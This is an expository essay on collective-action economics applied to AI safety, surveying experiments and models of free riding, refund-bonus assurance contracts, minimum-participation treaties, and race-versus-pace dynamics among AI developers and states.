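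The results refute Olson's strongest claim, that a large group will give almost nothing when each contribution has a negligible effect on the giver. In groups of 100 with the lower return, people gave nearly a third of their money in the first round, although they lost 98 cents on each euro they gave. But giving fell to less than 4 per cent by the last round. The weaker claim, that people give less when the same total benefit is spread over more people, fits the data.

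Larger groups gave slightly more when the return to each member stayed the same. This would make sense if people cared about their total impact, since a euro then helped 100 people instead of 60. Weimann and colleagues instead suggest that people cooperate when the mutual benefit is easy to see. In a group of 60, giving benefits the group only if each member's return exceeds one sixtieth of a euro, or about 1.7 cents. A return of 2 cents is barely enough, and those groups gave the least. Results from eight further combinations of group size and return supported this explanation.

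Isaac, Walker and Williams reported similar evidence in 1994. According to Weimann and colleagues, most of the large groups in that study had much higher returns, which made giving cheaper. Seven groups of 40 had a return of only 3 cents per dollar. They gave something at first, but less than groups with higher returns, and their giving declined faster. The only one of the seven to play for cash in a single session was giving nothing by the tenth round.

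### News that others will take part

Political protests allow a test with far larger groups. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,234 university students before Hong Kong's annual pro-democracy march on 1 July 2016. A week before the march, the students said whether they planned to attend and guessed what percentage of the other students in the study planned to. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two thirds of the students the true figure, which was 17 per cent.

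| Student's earlier guess | Effect of the news on expected turnout | Marched without the news | Marched after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | +4.5 points | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Above 17% | −9.5 points | 0.9% | 7.3% |

Students marched less when the news raised their expectations of turnout and more when it lowered them. The 2.1-point fall was significant only at the 10 per cent level, while the evidence for the 6.4-point rise was stronger. Both results depend on few people, since the percentages imply only 37 marchers, with 18 in the bottom right cell and one in the cell to its left. Students also reported their own attendance, although a separate check suggested that they answered most sensitive political questions honestly.

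About 26,000 people marched, far fewer than the students had expected, but still too many for any one student to have plausibly decided the outcome. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students may have treated turnout as a threshold public good, feared a crackdown on a large march, or wanted to show commitment by joining a small one. Among the marchers, those who had learned that turnout would be lower than they thought had friends with more extreme views, which fits the last explanation.

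Other field experiments have also found that people contribute less when they expect others to contribute more. Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021), in *Free-Riding for Future*, gave randomly chosen adults in Germany's four largest cities information that changed their beliefs about turnout at a climate protest. Each extra percentage point of expected turnout reduced the average person's probability of attending by 0.67 points. Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022) found that party canvassers did less work after learning that more of their peers planned to canvass than they had expected.

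But the reaction varies by group and setting. In another experiment, Hager found that right-wing activists in Germany were less willing to attend a rally when they expected more of their own side to come, while left-wing activists were more willing to join a counter-rally. Cantoni and colleagues expect their result to apply mainly to long-running movements in places with some political freedom, and not necessarily to a single attempt to topple a dictator.

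### Large and small allies

Members of a group also differ in how much they stand to gain. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) explained why the largest member of an alliance may pay more than its share, or even pay alone. Their model treats defence as a summation good and assumes each country considers only its own interests.

Suppose a unit of defence costs 1. When the alliance has *x* units, one more is worth 20/*x* to a large country and 5/*x* to a small one. Alone, the large country would buy 20 units and the small one 5. If both kept doing so as allies, they would have 25 units, and another unit would be worth only 0.8 to the large country and 0.2 to the small one, so both would want to cut back. The large country stops cutting when the total reaches 20, but at that level another unit is worth only 0.25 to the small country, so it buys nothing.

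The large country then gets 80 per cent of the benefit and pays the whole cost. The alliance also has too little defence, since the two countries together would gain from more units up to a total of 25. Olson and Zeckhauser add that the imbalance is less extreme in practice, because free protection leaves a small country with more money and it may spend some of that on its own forces.

They tested the model on 1964 data for 14 NATO members. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national income on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Across all 14, the rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and the share it spent was 0.49, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. This was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, but the correlation falls to 0.36 without the United States.

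Portugal was the main exception. It had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 per cent, the second-highest share, partly because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Among the other 13 countries, the correlation is 0.73. The model allows for such cases, because a country will pay more for forces that also serve its own purposes. It also allows for a country near the enemy to value defence more than its size suggests.

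That helps explain why the pattern has weakened at NATO's eastern edge. By 2024, Poland was spending a larger share of its national income on defence than the United States. But spending data alone can't easily refute a model that can explain any small country's high spending by its private interests or location.

With a threshold, the largest member can avoid paying alone. Suppose the safeguard costs 30 and is worth 40 to one large developer and 10 to each of four small ones. The large developer would pay the whole 30 if it had to, for a net gain of 10. But in another equilibrium, it pays 22 and the others pay 2 each. Every developer is then pivotal, so a small one that withdrew would save 2 but lose the 10 that the safeguard is worth to it.

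The small developers will pay only if they believe the large one will not cover the shortfall. Olson and Zeckhauser doubted that a large ally could credibly threaten to leave a shortfall, because it would lose the most by carrying out the threat.

### A few large developers and two leading states

Advanced AI has a few large developers and two leading states, the United States and China. Applying these theories to these developers and states is an inference, since the experiments studied individuals and the alliance data concern defence.

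Olson's argument gives little reason to think that group size alone will prevent cooperation among so few actors. Each can see, at least partly, what the others do, and each contribution is large enough to matter. If a safeguard requires two states to take part, each is pivotal exactly when the other takes part, so its perceived pivotality is how likely it thinks the other is to do so.

Much safety research is a summation good. For such goods, the alliance model predicts that whoever values the result most will pay a disproportionate share, that the others will contribute less in response, and that the total will still be too low. An actor's size in this model is how much it has at stake, not its revenue. A low-revenue company could count as large if its leaders care greatly about safety, as could a wealthy donor among many small ones or a state that expects to bear much of the harm.

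Rivalry may weaken this prediction. Allies usually lose if one of them collapses, whereas a company may gain when a competitor fails. A large developer might therefore refuse to fund work that helped its competitors catch up, even if it valued the work more than anyone else.

For weakest-link safeguards, such as protection against misuse, the largest developer may do better to pay for smaller companies' precautions than to spend more on its own. Protection against misuse could also require everyone who deploys a capable model to act. That group may be much larger than the group of leading developers, and each newcomer would then raise the number that must take part.

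## Conditional pledges, refunds and minimum participation

A developer may refuse to pay for a shared safeguard because it fears too few others will pay, or because it hopes enough others will. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, distinguishes these problems using a plain that will flood unless the residents build a dike six feet high. A resident who works on the dike wastes the effort if the others abandon it, which Tabarrok calls a problem of assurance. A resident who stays at home while the others finish it is free riding. Better terms for contributing can largely solve the assurance problem, but free riding is harder to remove.

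### Conditional cooperation and conditional commitments

Conditional cooperation, or giving more when one expects others to give, is common. Thöni and Volk analysed a well-known public good experiment and 17 replications, and classed 62 per cent of contributors as conditional cooperators (cited in Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021, *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*).

A conditional commitment is a promise to contribute that takes effect only if enough others contribute too. It is a term in an agreement rather than a personal trait, so even a completely selfish company could make one. Conditional cooperators, who are willing to contribute if others do, may also need one. Tabarrok imagines a town on a flood plain that needs a dike. Nobody there would knowingly free ride, but nobody knows that the others feel the same way. If each resident expects the others to stay at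 home, all stay at home and the plain floods. They would build the dike if each promised to work on the condition that enough others did.

### Money-back guarantees

Economists call the threshold in a fundraising campaign a provision point. Many campaigns combine it with a money-back guarantee, under which contributors get a refund if the total falls short. For the five developers, a payment of 10 is then lost only if the safeguard works. Let *q* be a developer's chance of being pivotal and *r* the chance that at least two others pay. A developer with no other motive should pay if

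*q* × 30 > *r* × 10

Without a refund, the right-hand side would be 10. The table shows a developer's expected gain from paying under three sets of terms. In the last column, an organiser adds a bonus of 2 to each refund.

| Chance that each other developer pays | No refund | Refund | Refund and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8.5 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 30% | −2.1 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
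| 70% | −2.1 | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| 90% | −8.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The refund makes paying worthwhile for a developer that is pessimistic about whether the others will pay. It barely changes the incentive for an optimistic one, which still prefers to let the others pay. Without refunds, contributions collapse if the others' chance of paying falls below 38 per cent. With refunds, paying is worthwhile whenever that chance is above zero and below 67 per cent. If each of the five developers pays with a probability of 67 per cent, the safeguard works 79 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent in the better of the two equilibria without refunds.

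It is still an equilibrium for nobody to pay, because a developer that expects no one else to pay can only get its own money back. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, argued that sensible players would avoid this outcome. In their game, people can contribute any amount. Suppose a streetlight costs 1 and each of two neighbours values it at 0.6. Any two contributions that total exactly 1 are an equilibrium if neither is above 0.6, since giving less would lose the light and giving more would waste money. But it is also an equilibrium for both to give nothing, because neither would pay the whole cost alone.

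Their argument against the bad equilibrium starts from the fact that a neighbour who offers 0.6 or more gains nothing. Each can therefore expect the other to offer less than 0.6, so an offer of 0.4 or less could never get the light built. Offering a little more than 0.4 costs nothing if the campaign fails and may bring a gain if it succeeds, so both should do so. Either neighbour would then profit from covering any remaining shortfall, and the only equilibria left are those in which they build the light.

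This reasoning requires each neighbour to know how much the other values the light. Bagnoli and Lipman warn that people who don't know this may offer too little, gambling that the campaign will succeed anyway. A single round of contributions also works badly for a good with several levels. Suppose each neighbour values a first light at 1 and a second at 0.7, and that one light costs 1 and two cost 2.3. Two lights are best for the neighbours together, but at least one of them must pay more than 1. That neighbour could save 1 by giving less and lose only the second light, worth 0.7.

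Bagnoli and Lipman's solution is to raise money for one level of the public good at a time. Bagnoli, Ben-David and McKee (1992) tested this kind of game in *Voluntary provision of public goods*, and groups did not consistently reach the efficient outcome. Much safety research has no natural all-or-nothing point, so a fundraiser would have to divide it into projects that each need a fixed sum.

### Refunds in the laboratory

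*Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions* (Cadsby and Maynes, 1999) compared groups with and without a money-back guarantee. Each group had ten students, who each received 10 tokens per round for 14 or 25 rounds and could contribute any part of them. If the group reached its threshold of 25, 50 or 75 tokens, every member received a reward. The table combines only the sessions whose threshold and reward were used both with and without the guarantee.

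| Threshold | Success without refund | Success with refund | Average total in last round without refund | Average total in last round with refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 36% of rounds | 41% of rounds | 16 | 22 |
| 50 | 14% | 38% | 20 | 53 |
| 75 | 8% | 24% | 7 | 72 |

The guarantee helped most when the threshold was high and people had more to lose. At a threshold of 75, groups without refunds had almost stopped contributing by the last round, while those with refunds were still giving about 72 tokens. But the groups with refunds often fell a few tokens short and reached the target in only a quarter of rounds. The comparison covers 28 groups, and the mix of rewards differed somewhat between the two rules.

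Groups in threshold games are also generally more likely to succeed when the good is more valuable. In Cadsby and Maynes's sessions without refunds, groups that needed 50 tokens never succeeded when the reward was 7.5 tokens each, but succeeded in 24 of 50 rounds when it was 40. A refund is therefore most useful for a safeguard that is expensive and only moderately valuable to each payer.

### Bonuses for backing a failed campaign

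Tabarrok proposed paying people who agree to contribute to a campaign that then fails. With a bonus of 2 and a threshold of three, nobody paying is no longer an equilibrium, because a lone payer would collect the bonus. But two of the five developers can still free ride.

Requiring all five payments also eliminates free riding. A developer that agrees to pay gets 2 if anyone else refuses and nets 20 if everyone agrees, while one that refuses always gets nothing. Agreeing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do, so Tabarrok called this a dominant assurance contract. If all five agree, the organiser pays no bonus.

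Requiring everyone's agreement is risky when the organiser does not know how much each person values the good, since a single refusal stops the project. Tabarrok shows that a profit-seeking organiser should set the required number close to the number of people it expects to accept, because each acceptance is then most likely to be pivotal. How often the contract succeeds depends on how much people's valuations differ. In one of his examples, valuations are spread evenly between zero and one, and the contract succeeds only about half the time. In another, the valuations of 100 people cluster around the average, and it succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time.

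*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) reported the first experiment on refund bonuses. People responded to the incentives broadly as predicted, with some systematic deviations. Cason and colleagues later ran two-minute campaigns in which ten students tried to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project worth about 600 to the group. Each student knew only what the project was worth to them, and everyone could see contributions as they arrived. All failed campaigns refunded contributions, and some added a 20 per cent bonus, either on all contributions or only on those made in the first minute.

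| | No bonus | Bonus on all contributions | Bonus in first minute only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that succeeded | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall in failed campaigns | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Campaigns that reached a pivotal point | 65% | 94% | 89% |
| Median time of that point | 88 seconds | 110 seconds | 58 seconds |

The pivotal point is the moment when at least one person would gain by covering the whole remaining shortfall alone. From then on, the group no longer needs collective action, but its members may still wait for one another to pay. About a third of the campaigns without a bonus that reached the pivotal point failed. Campaigns were about 8 per cent more likely to succeed if they reached it ten seconds earlier. A bonus on all contributions brought more campaigns to the pivotal point, but often only in the last few seconds.

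The timing results are also evidence of conditional cooperation. Cason and colleagues proved that when failed campaigns give refunds, early contributions should not affect selfish players' chance of success. Yet in campaigns without a bonus, students who had seen others give little in the first minute were less likely to give in the second.

Someone has to guarantee the bonuses, which cost an average of 21 experimental dollars per campaign when they covered all contributions and 13 when they covered only early ones. Cason and colleagues calculate that if the project really cost 273 and the fundraiser kept the difference, early bonuses would slightly raise the fundraiser's average return, from 15.4 to 16.4. But every project in the experiment was worth funding, and bonuses would cost more for projects that few people wanted. In *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024), fundraisers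 with strong projects are more likely to offer a bonus because they are less likely to have to pay it, so contributors can treat the offer as a sign of quality.

Bonuses can also help when some people profit from refusing. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports an experiment in which a project needed several owners to sell their assets, and those who held out could earn more than those who sold. By the second half of the sessions, a refund bonus had raised sales by 35 per cent and nearly doubled how often groups met the threshold.

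A philanthropist or government could offer AI developers a similar bonus. A developer that signed up only to collect the bonus would still have to pay if enough others signed. The offer would work less well on a developer that would gain if the project failed, for example because the safeguard would help its competitors more.

### Non-binding pledges

A pledge offers no refund and is not legally binding, but it can help others predict what the pledger will do. In their experiment on uncertain thresholds, Carlsson and colleagues had each student play once without communication and then again in a new group after exchanging pledges. Students did not learn the first result before playing again.

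| Good and threshold | Chance of success without pledges | Chance of success with pledges | Students who gave exactly what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link, known | 30% | 90% | 77% |
| Weakest-link, wide range | 2% | 15% | 51% |
| Summation, known | 30% | 60% | 52% |
| Summation, wide range | 37% | 50% | 44% |

Pledges helped most for the weakest-link good with a known threshold, where one broken pledge could make the whole group fail. Students were also more likely to keep a promise if others had made similar ones, as conditional cooperators would.

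Pledges do not always work. Students in Barrett and Dannenberg's games often broke theirs when the threshold was uncertain, and Carlsson and colleagues cite two earlier public good experiments in which purely numerical pledges had no net effect. Developers should therefore be careful about relying on announcements alone, particularly if each thinks the others could make up for its shortfall.

### Binding votes

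A vote can make proposed contributions binding. In *Voting on contributions to a threshold public goods game*, Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer (2014) put students into groups of five whose combined contributions had to reach a threshold of 16 to 24 units, with every whole number equally likely. Each member lost 10 units of money if the group fell short. Some groups had up to ten rounds to agree unanimously on what each member would pay, and nobody paid if they failed to agree. Other groups contributed individually in each of ten rounds without voting.

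When all members had the same costs, 15 of the 16 voting groups reached the threshold. Only two of eight groups without a vote did so in their last round. The vote removed both problems that Tabarrok describes, because members could neither pay alone nor refuse to pay without giving up the whole agreement.

The advantage of voting was much smaller when some members could contribute more cheaply than others. Fourteen of 16 voting groups succeeded, compared with six of eight groups without a vote, and the difference was not statistically significant. Agreement also took longer. No voting group chose the cheapest division, in which the low-cost members would have contributed the most. Nearly all chose equal earnings for everyone, which cost the group about 3 per cent of its potential total earnings.

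### Treaties with a minimum number of members

Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of states have ratified them. Suppose each of ten states can accept a limit on AI development that costs it 10 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 4. No state would accept the limit alone, but each would net 30 if all ten did. If the treaty requires all ten to join and every state believes this rule will hold, each state is pivotal and should join.

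But if one state refused to join, the other nine would not want to enforce the rule. They could still net 26 each by going ahead, and the state that refused would get 36. It can therefore expect them to lower the minimum. Barrett's work on self-enforcing treaties shows how severely this limits cooperation. In this example, the threat to let the treaty fail is credible only with a minimum of three. Three members net 2 each, but if one left, the remaining two would lose 2 each by continuing, so they would stop. With four members, any state that left could expect the other three to continue.

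Penalties for staying out can support a larger treaty. Suppose members restrict trade with non-members, at no cost to themselves, and a non-member loses 1 for each state that has joined. Joining is then worthwhile for any state once seven others are members. A minimum of eight members keeps early joiners from bearing the costs of a small treaty, and the remaining two states will want to join once it takes effect. No state has to threaten to abandon the limit, but members must be willing to restrict trade.

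The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after being ratified by at least 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members. The protocol was an easier case than most, because official American estimates suggested that the United States would benefit from cutting these chemicals even if it acted alone.

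Making a state pivotal also gives it bargaining power. To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed ratification by industrialised countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, this threshold could not be met without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. This resembles Olson's prediction that people whose pledges are decisive will hold out for a bribe.

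### Checking that members comply

A minimum-participation clause requires enough states to ratify an agreement, but it does not ensure that they comply afterwards. In the laboratory, the experimenter holds the contributions, so nobody can promise to pay and then secretly keep the money. Developers that fund a joint safeguard could similarly pay into an account run by a third party, but a slowdown cannot be secured this way. In the ten-state example, a member that secretly ignored the limit would get 36 instead of 30, and states that expected such cheating would again fear restraining themselves in vain. Inspectors would need to be able to detect large training runs, and members would need a response to violations that they were willing to carry out.

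A developer that pauses while waiting for others cannot get the lost time back, so its commitment should begin only when enough others have signed. The threat to call off the slowdown is most credible if the slowdown works only when every leading developer joins, because the rest would then gain nothing by continuing without one of them. But then a single undetected violation would also defeat the slowdown.

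## Safety decisions among competitors

In the games described so far, a player who pays gives something up and leaves no one else worse off. AI developers also compete with one another, so a company that delays a release for safety may lose customers to a rival that does not. The rival then benefits from both the extra safety and the new customers.

Suppose each of the five developers that pays for the safeguard also loses business worth 15, split equally among those that don't pay. If three pay, each gets 30 from the safeguard, spends 10 and loses 15, for a net gain of 5. If one of them withdrew, the safeguard would fail, but that developer would gain 10, its one-third share of the 30 in business lost by the two still paying. It therefore withdraws even though it is pivotal. The only remaining equilibrium is for nobody to pay. Three developers will keep paying only if each loses business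 worth 12 or less.

The five developers together would still gain 120 from three payments, because any business one of them loses goes to another. If all five had to pay, none would lose business to the others.

### The AI race experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, asked pairs of people to play rival companies. Their main analysis covers 338 participants recruited online. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a company forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also had a higher immediate payoff, with 2.4 units against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100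 units, worth £2, and companies that tied split the prize.

At the end of the race, a winner who had always played unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything they had earned in it, depending on the condition. The risk was proportionally lower for winners who had played unsafe less often, and losers faced no risk.

The table shows a player's average earnings in units when both players make the same choice in every round. The last column shows how often participants played unsafe from the second round on.

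| Maximum risk | Safe against safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 56.4% |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, unsafe development yields a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, a player choosing between fixed strategies of safe and unsafe development does best by matching the rival.

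Fernández Domingos and Han's two main preregistered predictions were that people would play unsafe less often at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and that people's taste for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, would predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10 per cent condition after behaviour had differed from their original model's predictions. In a simple comparison, unsafe play was significantly more common in that condition than in the other two, but the difference was not significant after they controlled for participants' characteristics.

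Their other findings come from exploratory analyses, which they chose after seeing the first results. The odds that a player chose unsafe development roughly doubled if the rival had done so in the previous round. When they allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Each step a player was behind raised the odds of unsafe play by about a third, but only if both players had just played safe, and the result was significant in only some analyses. For players who had just played unsafe, the estimated odds of unsafe play fell as they fell further behind. The increase after safe play may also have a cause other than fear of falling behind, because only winners could lose their earnings, so a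 player who expected to lose could collect the higher payments for unsafe development without risk.

Playing safe in this experiment protected only the player who did it, and the players had no total to reach together, so this was not a threshold public good, unlike the experiments in which a whole group suffered a loss. The results therefore show how people react to a rival when caution slows them down, but not what they would pay to prevent a disaster that would hit both companies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had leading language models play the same race and found that their strategies were more extreme than people's, so AI models cannot easily stand in for people in further experiments of this kind.

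### Racing and pacing under a shared disaster

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race between two profit-maximising firms in which a disaster ruins both. They ask when the firms would pace themselves without government intervention, a question that became topical after AI executives publicly called for pacing in 2026.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing). Its capability is the total of its past progress. The safety threshold is the highest capability that is currently safe, so it is a ceiling on capability, not a minimum level of contributions. It rises at a constant speed *g*, which is slower than racing.

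The risk of disaster depends on the more capable firm. There is no risk while that firm is at or below the safety threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk stays the same or grows as the firm moves further past it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Restraint is therefore a weakest-link good, because the less restrained firm determines the risk for both.

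In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows at a rate *α* when it races and shrinks at a rate *β* when its rival races, with *α* greater than *β*. They compare two patterns of behaviour. In the first, both firms always race. In the second, firms that are level on the safety threshold advance together at the threshold's speed, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and a leader slows down or pauses when that is its best response.

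Which pattern is an equilibrium depends on how the risk of disaster while racing compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*) × *α*

The lower cutoff is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down. The higher cutoff is the growth a firm gives up when it slows down alone, which is larger because the rival keeps racing and takes business from it.

Suppose racing raises a firm's profit at a rate of 40 per cent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 30 per cent, and the safety threshold moves at half of full speed. If the risk is constant above the threshold, the cutoffs are 5 and 20 per cent a year.

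| Annual risk of disaster while racing | Which pattern is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing |
| 5–20% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 20% | Only pacing |

Below 5 per cent, either firm can do better by racing ahead than by joint pacing, however its rival responds. Above 20 per cent, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never slowed.

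Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With a risk of 10 per cent and a discount rate of 15 per cent a year, permanent pacing is worth ten years of current profits to each firm, while permanent racing is worth only 6.7 years. Both firms would prefer that both pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

Pacing is easier to sustain when the risk is higher, when firms are more patient and when safety advances faster. Faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, but it also lets pacing firms grow faster, and Fudenberg and Koh show that the second effect matters at least as much. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, firms lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so they race even if they would have paced from a safer starting point.

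The model's result depends most on the assumption that both firms know where the safety threshold is and cannot change how fast it moves. Real developers do not know how much capability is safe, and the experiments with uncertain thresholds suggest that this uncertainty would make it harder for them to stop in time. Developers can also fund safety research, which the model leaves out. The model also assumes that firms care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

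### When one firm's pause changes the total risk

The more capable firm determines the risk, so a leader can lower the risk alone while it stays ahead. A follower's pause does not reduce the current risk. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader on the safety threshold slows to the threshold's speed while its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both remain safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has gained only a short period of safety and lost its lead, which leaves it about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start. Before slowing down, a leader therefore has to judge whether its rival will also slow down after catching up.

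*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race. Suppose that deploying a powerful system carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster, and that if one company waits, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous one. The company faces the same expected loss either way, so only the prize for being first affects its decision.

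This is the replacement excuse in mathematical form, and it too assumes that someone else will certainly do equal harm. If waiting instead reduced the risk from 20 to 15 per cent, a company that stood to lose 1,000 in a disaster would gain 50 by waiting. Tan defends the assumption for a race already under way, in which each side takes its rival's acceleration for granted. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the period before a race. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the risk outweighs the advantage of moving first. To stop a race already under way, Tan proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm, or requiring the winner to share the prize.

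In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each company adds to the total risk, so one company's restraint always helps a little. In the main scenario, three companies each spend half their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would almost halt this research and reduce the risk to 6 per cent. If only one company followed the rule, the other two would cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk would fall to 57 per cent. That is 27 per cent of the reduction that would occur if all three followed it.

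Gan also separates the ordinary public good problem from the effect of competition by calculating how much a month's delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile. The figures are reductions in cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small.

| Who decides, and what they take into account | Reduction needed to justify a month's delay |
|---|---|
| All three companies together | 0.25 points |
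| One company that counts only its own share of the harm | 0.75 points |
| One company that could also lose the prize to a rival | 8.3 points |

By this calculation, competition raises the threshold far more than free riding does. But Gan chose a value for how much companies care about being first that would make them race at the assumed speed, rather than measuring it, so the large effect of competition follows mainly from that assumption. The conclusion also depends on the assumed danger. Competition explains about 65 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule when the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent, but only 44 per cent when it is 25 per cent. Both shares are averages of two methods of calculation.

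### Hidden capabilities and the number of rivals

Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not immediately notice that a company has stopped pacing. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model by letting firms see each other's capabilities only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead that its rival can never close, because both firms race at the same speed once the rival finds out.

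In the example with cutoffs of 5 and 20 per cent, pacing can survive a lag of up to about three years and four months if the annual risk of disaster is 10 per cent, but only about eight months if it is 6 per cent. Firms will not pace if the risk is below 5 per cent, however short the lag, and pacing is an equilibrium if the risk is above 20 per cent, however long the lag. Firms that want to pace can therefore gain from revealing their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest doing this through outside evaluators such as METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI models.

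An older model suggests the opposite. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random from zero to *μ* and chooses a level of precaution from zero to one. The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. Its precaution is the probability that its AI is safe, and if the AI is unsafe, every team suffers a disaster. Enmity, *e*, ranges from zero, where teams don't mind a rival succeeding, to one, where they consider it as bad as a disaster.

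If no team knows anything about capabilities, each chooses a precaution level of

*μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or full precaution if the result is above one. A team's precautions matter only if it wins, and each of *n* identical teams has a one-in-*n* chance of winning. Adding teams therefore makes each team's precautions less likely to be decisive, and each team takes fewer of them.

The next table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2, meaning the largest possible difference in capability is worth twice as much as dropping all precautions.

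| What teams know | Two teams, full enmity | Five teams, full enmity | Five teams, half the enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Teams that know their own capability take risks when that capability is low. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team cuts its precautions when the second-best team is close behind.

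Whether information about a race makes it safer depends on whether rivals can react to it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its precautions once, so knowing that the race is close only gives it a reason to take risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any time, and a firm that knows its rival would notice and respond has less reason to speed up. Developers that release one AI model after another are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms, though a final sprint that left no time to respond would be more like Armstrong and colleagues' race.

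Gan considers a more radical form of openness, in which every company publishes its capability research immediately. No company could then get ahead, and in the model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that in practice publication is delayed and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read it too.

More rivals usually increase the danger. In Gan's main scenario, companies devote 11 per cent of their computing power to capability research when there are two of them, 50 per cent when there are three and 95 per cent, the most the model allows, when there are four. But Armstrong and colleagues found that more rivals can reduce the danger when capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability. With half the enmity and a *μ* of 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only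 weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, taking more precautions can only make a team less likely to finish first. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* objected that developers need at least some safety for their systems to work in the real world. Competition would encourage precautions up to that point.

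### When safe conduct spreads

Fudenberg and Koh's model does not determine whether developers will race or pace when both are equilibria. Evolutionary models address a similar question by assuming that developers tend to copy whoever is earning the most. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers race in pairs. Some always follow safety procedures, some never do, and some start out safe and then copy their rival's previous move. Unsafe developers are *s* times as fast but lose everything with probability *p*.

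If the race is short, nearly all the value lies in the final prize. Two unsafe developers finish *s* times as fast as two safe ones, but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. Everyone is therefore better off if all are safe when

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

Safe conduct needs a higher risk than this to spread. On average, a safe developer wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, which is three times as much before speed and risk come in. Safe conduct spreads only when

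*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between the two thresholds, unsafe conduct spreads even though everyone would be better off if all developers were safe. With five developers in each race, the higher threshold rises to 94 per cent, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the safe ones.

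Starting safe and then copying the rival does not help in a short race, because the unsafe rival is already ahead. In a long race, income earned along the way matters more than the final prize, and safe conduct spreads more easily. When the risk is low, safe conduct can spread too far, so that everyone would gain from faster, less careful development.

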